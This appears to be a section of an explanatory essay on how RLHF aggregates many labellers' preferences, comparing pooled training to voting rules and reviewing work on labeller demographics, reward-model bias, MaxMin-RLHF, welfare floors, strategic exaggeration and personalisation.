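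Suppose Ana supplies 80% of the labels on every question, and Ben and Cal supply 10% each. Training on the pooled labels then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a labeller at random for each question and letting that person choose the answer, with Ana chosen 80% of the time. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the planner chooses the weights, but here they depend on whom the company recruits and how long each labeller works. These weights also apply to choices rather than to utilities, as Harsanyi's do, so if labellers always pick what they prefer, caring more about a question gives a labeller no more influence over it.

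This result is compatible with the Borda count result because the two assume different versions of step 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that gives each of two answers as often as the fitted scores predict. If 60% of labels favour the blunt answer over the tactful one, the model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time. If developers instead push the model hard towards the highest score, it almost always gives the blunt answer, so the majority gets more than its share of influence and the other 40% of labels have almost no effect.

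Drawing a labeller at random means nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. But it can do arbitrarily badly when a few people strongly prefer one option and most people slightly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find that pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

In the chatbot data from 2,387 people, both RLHF and the rule that maximised total utility left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A single model can avoid this harm if its designers require that nobody end up worse off than under random choices. This requirement in effect gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise be harmed, and it can lower average welfare.

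### Who the labellers are

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents of six families of language models for information about the labellers. The most detailed accounts are from 2022. OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. Anthropic's labellers that year all lived in the United States, and 68% were White.

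OpenAI also selected its contractors partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better. This is a sensible way to screen out careless labellers, but it can also exclude people because their values differ from the researchers'. Anthropic did not screen its labellers for agreement.

Chalkidis found almost nothing about labellers' backgrounds in the documents for later models. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgements come from a very small group of labellers, some of whom work for the developer. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found that training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in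 2024 to about 40. New criteria and a different list of companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies on both lists also scored lower.

Developers also increasingly use AI models to compare answers, sometimes against a written list of principles. The resulting preferences depend on whoever wrote the principles and on whatever shaped the model that applies them. Rawat notes that these preferences no longer trace back to a sample of people.

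### Whose views the scores reflect

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven publicly available reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared the models' scores with the answers of 60 social groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worse. Instructing a model to take a particular group's perspective did not correct this.

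Elle converts each model's scores into percentages and compares them with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. A model that scores all the answers about equally will look closest to whichever group is most divided, whatever its labellers thought, so this result can't be used to infer who labelled the data.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluated 27 reward models for stereotypes. The leading ones preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but stereotypical sentences about gender and professions. These tendencies can cancel out, so a model can have an overall bias score near zero without being neutral about any of the four.

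A reward model's preferences come from the labels and also from the existing language model that developers usually build it from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found this influence of the starting model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

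The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both starting points on the same comparisons. So even a perfectly representative group of labellers would not fully determine the weights, because some of the model's preferences come from text that its developers never asked anyone to judge.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers choose labellers who reflect the population a model will serve, and that they publish each person's labels as well as the pooled result. Other people could then recalculate the scores with different weights or a different rule for combining the labels.

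## Giving an AI system an explicit rule

Training on pooled labels applies a rule much like the Borda count, usually without anyone choosing it. Some researchers have instead picked a rule first and trained a model to follow it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt that used a version of maximin.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model cannot fully match a group's preferences, and that the mismatch grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more unusual. Their method therefore gives each group its own reward model.

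1. Developers decide how many groups to look for and start with one reward model for each.
2. They assign each labeller to the reward model that best predicts all of that labeller's choices.
3. They refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, then reassign everyone, and continue until the groups settle.
4. They find the group whose reward model gives the language model's current answers the lowest average score, adjust the language model to raise that score, and check again.

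In a small test, 80% of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and so gave nothing up.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with conflicting tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than chance. After ordinary RLHF on such data, the minority preferred the new model's answers to the original model's only 45% to 46% of the time. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figure was 56% to 60%, and the majority did no worse.

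Part of that improvement came from the data. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the separate reward models on groups of equal size, and ordinary RLHF on equal groups already gave the second group 52% to 54%. The remaining gain of 2 to 8 percentage points could be chance, because they used only 50 test questions.

Maximin also requires level comparisons, meaning comparisons of how well served each group is, and the reward models' scores don't allow these. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's model doesn't change the choices it predicts. But that group then looks better served, and training may shift to the other group. Developers could measure each group's gain from a shared starting point, such as the original model's answers. This would set a zero point for each group's scores, but it would hide any disadvantage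 a group had at the start.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) improves on the method by learning what the groups' preferences have in common, so that a small group benefits from everyone's labels. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it served minority groups better than MaxMin-RLHF did, especially very small groups. It also gives the first estimate of how many extra comparisons the maximin objective needs. That number can grow in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, so halving Δ can multiply it by 16. Δ is the smallest difference between groups in how varied their ideal models' answers would be.

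### What a second question reveals

Applying any rule that takes inequality into account requires knowing how utilities are spread across people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but a rule that gives priority to the worse off ranks the first answer higher.

If each person compares the two answers once, half will choose each, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Having each person compare a second, similar pair distinguishes a real split from indifference, because people with real preferences choose the same way twice. This works only if we know which labels came from the same person, and MaxMin-RLHF also needs this information to find its groups.

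*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) considers people whose utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest total utility, but not to apply a rule that accounts for inequality. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of people's weights, and so is one graded comparison, in which people also indicate how much better one answer is.

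The feature model ties every pair of answers to the same few weights, so labels on one pair also give information about other pairs. Without that link, one comparison per person in the earlier example could not reveal whether a new answer raised average utility. We still have to assume a common scale across people. Graded comparisons help only if "much better" means the same to Ana as it does to Cal.

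### Whose feedback to collect

Asking people more questions costs money, so developers often use an AI model to predict most of the labels. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which comparisons to send to humans when the budget covers only a fifth of them.

They measure a person's utility as 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent her. This shows how accurately the training data reflect her preferences, not how much she likes the trained model's answers. They combine these utilities using a rule from the same family as Atkinson's, with e set to 0 or 6, and can give a chosen group extra weight. An algorithm then selects comparisons one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest estimated increase in the total. It estimates where the guesses are wrong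 by checking them against three other AI models.

In four collections of invented personas, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of them raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points when e was 0. It also gave the group more than a third of the budget and lowered both average utility and the utility of the worst-represented tenth. Raising e to 6 partly reversed these losses.

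Without any favoured group, raising e to 6 improved the position of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. One reason is that Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every utility before applying the formula. A small gain to someone at 0.77 then counts about 1.8 times as much as the same gain to someone at 0.90, instead of about 2.5 times as much without the added 0.5. The choice of zero affects how much priority the worse off get, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cal.

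After training, the models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought. The choice of whom to favour hardly affected their results. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing comparisons with the researchers' algorithm instead of at random improved these measures by at least 0.37 points. So finding the model's mistakes mattered more than deciding which people to fix them for first, at least for synthetic personas whose utilities were already fairly close together.

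### A floor under the sum

A developer who likes the utilitarian sum but worries about the people who lose from it can set a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total utility while keeping everyone's expected utility at or above a chosen level. A lottery between P, Q and R shows how much extra weight the floor gives the people it protects.

Suppose the planner can draw lots between P, Q and R, and promises Ana, Ben and Cal an expected utility of at least 2 each. P has the highest total but gives Cal only 1. If the planner chooses P with probability 2/3 and Q with probability 1/3, Cal's expected utility is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and the expected total is 2/3 × 19 + 1/3 × 15 = 17.67. A higher chance of P would break the promise to Cal. Including R doesn't help, because it has a lower total than Q and is worse for Cal.

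Suppose we drop the floor and weight Cal's utility by 7/3 instead. P then scores 9 + 9 + 7/3 and Q scores 6 + 5 + 28/3, both 20.33, while R scores 16.67. Because P and Q tie for the highest score, any lottery between them maximizes the weighted sum, including the one that the floor required.

| Floor | Chance of P | Chance of Q | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 17.67 |
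| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 16.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Each extra unit promised to Cal lowers the total by 4/3. A floor of 1 still allows the option with the largest total, while a floor of 4, the highest the planner can guarantee, leads to the maximin option.

The promise covers only Cal's expected utility. With a floor of 2, he still gets P, with a utility of 1, two times out of three. That is poor protection in a one-off decision. The floor makes more sense for a chatbot that answers thousands of questions, because a regular user's average utility will be close to the expected utility.

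Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several ways to set the floor. One is that nobody should be worse off than if the model chose between answers at random. Another lets a person fall below that baseline by at most a small share, such as 5%, of the most the model could do for her. For both floors, we compare each person only with herself, so the unit we choose for Cal doesn't affect them. It does affect a floor of 2 for everyone, and the sum that the planner maximises above any floor.

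They also consider a condition under which people accept losses in proportion to the benefit to society. A number γ between 0 and 1 represents how public-spirited people are, and a person's loss times (1 − γ) must not exceed the average gain times γ. Moving from Q to P lowers Cal's utility by 3 and raises average utility by 4/3, so this condition allows the move only if γ is at least about 0.69. Someone has to choose γ for Cal, and the value they choose may overstate how public-spirited Cal is.

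### Floors for 2,387 people

Random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and lets her choose, harmed some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, as did the utilitarian sum and training on pooled labels. Floors on each person's welfare removed this harm, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. This loss came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with most of what the model would otherwise have done. Leaving one of them out would have let the model serve everybody else better.

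That is a drawback of protecting a minority, and it can be worth accepting. But the calculation would give a preference for cruelty the same protection as a preference for brevity, so a developer who wants to exclude spiteful preferences must do so before setting the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's utilities from at least 20 of her own choices, without asking how much she cared about each question. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, which again treats consistent choices as strong preferences. As a routine statistical precaution, their fitting method also pulls estimates towards zero when there is little data. As a result, if two people have the same preferences but one labelled 20 pairs and the other 200, the second will usually count for more in the sum.

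The estimates for individuals are also rough, correctly predicting 74.5% of the choices held back for testing. Wojtowicz and colleagues then fitted a more flexible model, in which a feature's value can rise or fall at a changing rate. If that model is right, using the simpler one reduces total welfare by only 4%. But the two models' figures for each person's welfare had a correlation of 0.79, so the choice of model could change who appears to need protection. A rule that guarantees something to every individual depends more on these individual figures than the sum does.

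### Who gains by exaggerating

A developer could avoid estimating utilities by asking people to report them, but people would then have a reason to lie. Cal prefers Q, and under the utilitarian sum he can get it by multiplying his reported utilities by more than 7/3, the weight at which P and Q tied. If he multiplies them by 10, Ana, who prefers R, can multiply hers by 6, which makes the totals 73 for P, 81 for Q and 82 for R. Ben then has a reason to multiply his by an even larger number.

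Maximin encourages people to exaggerate how badly off they are. If Ana subtracts 9 from all the utilities she reports, she appears to have 0 under P, −3 under Q and 1 under R. She then looks like the worst-off person in every plan, so maximin picks R, her favourite. Under a floor, Cal could claim to be worse off under P than he is, which would make Q more likely to be chosen.

Labellers who only pick the better of two answers have less room to exaggerate, but they still can. Someone who mildly prefers blunt answers might honestly pick them 60% of the time. By picking them every time, she makes her preference look stronger and pulls the model further towards it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the labeller when labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Once everyone always picks what they prefer, nobody can gain by lying, but the labels no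 longer show how strong anyone's preferences are.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a single dishonest person among k can pull a model substantially away from what is best for the group. They also proved that any method under which no one can gain by lying must produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. This is presumably a worst case, but it is severe because the loss grows with the number of people consulted.

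The method Kleine Buening and colleagues propose uses medians and leaves people a small incentive to lie. Suppose three people want answers of 100, 150 and 400 words. The average is 217 words, but it rises to 1,417 if the third person claims to want 4,000. The median is 150 either way. The researchers show that the model their method produces approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and labels grow, provided the labels cover enough kinds of answers.

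Random dictatorship completely removes the incentive to lie, but it can lower total welfare. For Ana, Ben and Cal, it picks each plan a third of the time, so the expected total is 16 instead of 19. In the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, it lost 16% of the best possible welfare for kidney allocation, 26% for chatbot answers, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems. The losses were larger where people were more evenly split.

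How much of this loss to accept depends on who supplies the labels. Paid contractors who will never use the model have little reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel. If a company let its users vote on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, campaigners on both sides would be tempted to exaggerate, so a rule that added up reported strength of feeling would be a bad choice.

### A separate model for each person

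A chatbot can answer each user differently, whereas Ana, Ben and Cal have to share one plan. If Ana gets blunt answers and Cal gets tactful ones, nobody has to decide whose preference matters more. Halpern and colleagues explain that few users supply enough data to train a separate reward model for each. Personalisation methods therefore treat each person's preferences as a mixture of a few common components, and can estimate that mixture from a handful of the person's choices.

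*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a small set of reward models, rather than one or millions, each with its own language model. The reward models are trained so that their rankings of answers split in about the same proportions as people's. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, about 60% of the reward models should score the blunt answer higher. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this doesn't require sorting people into groups. Keeping the average error to ε takes only on the order of 1/ε reward models. The set can also leave out extreme preferences and still match the population closely. This is convenient for developers, but none of the models may suit people with very unusual preferences.

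The developer still has to decide which model answers a given question. Drawing a model at random, in proportion to the share of the population it represents, is close to random dictatorship. Letting users pick a model works if they know what they want. The developer could also show each user several answers and let her choose.

A system that gives everyone the same shortlist also needs a rule for choosing what goes on it. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) describe a driver, Alice, who one time in ten mistakes the second-best of three routes for the best. A map that offers only the first and third routes prevents Alice's mistake, but it also stops a driver who prefers the second route from choosing it. Song and colleagues prove that a tool without randomness achieves the highest total utility. In some cases, though, only a tool whose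 shortlist varies at random makes every type of user better off than choosing alone. Like the planner's lottery, the random shortlist lets one system do something for people who want different things.

Separate models don't solve the problem when one person's answer affects somebody else. If a man wants help with a convincing scam, a model that follows his preferences would please him but not his victims. If two patients need the same kidney, an allocation system can't give both the decision they prefer. In cases like these, a planner has to weigh people's interests against each other.

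Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and that some researchers have called for limits on it. A chatbot that tells voters what they already believe can also affect other people in a less obvious way, through how those voters vote. A sensible compromise is to let users choose things like tone and length, and to apply one rule to answers that affect others. But people disagree about which answers those are. Some consider vaccine advice a private matter and others consider it a public one, and letting each user decide would already treat it as private.
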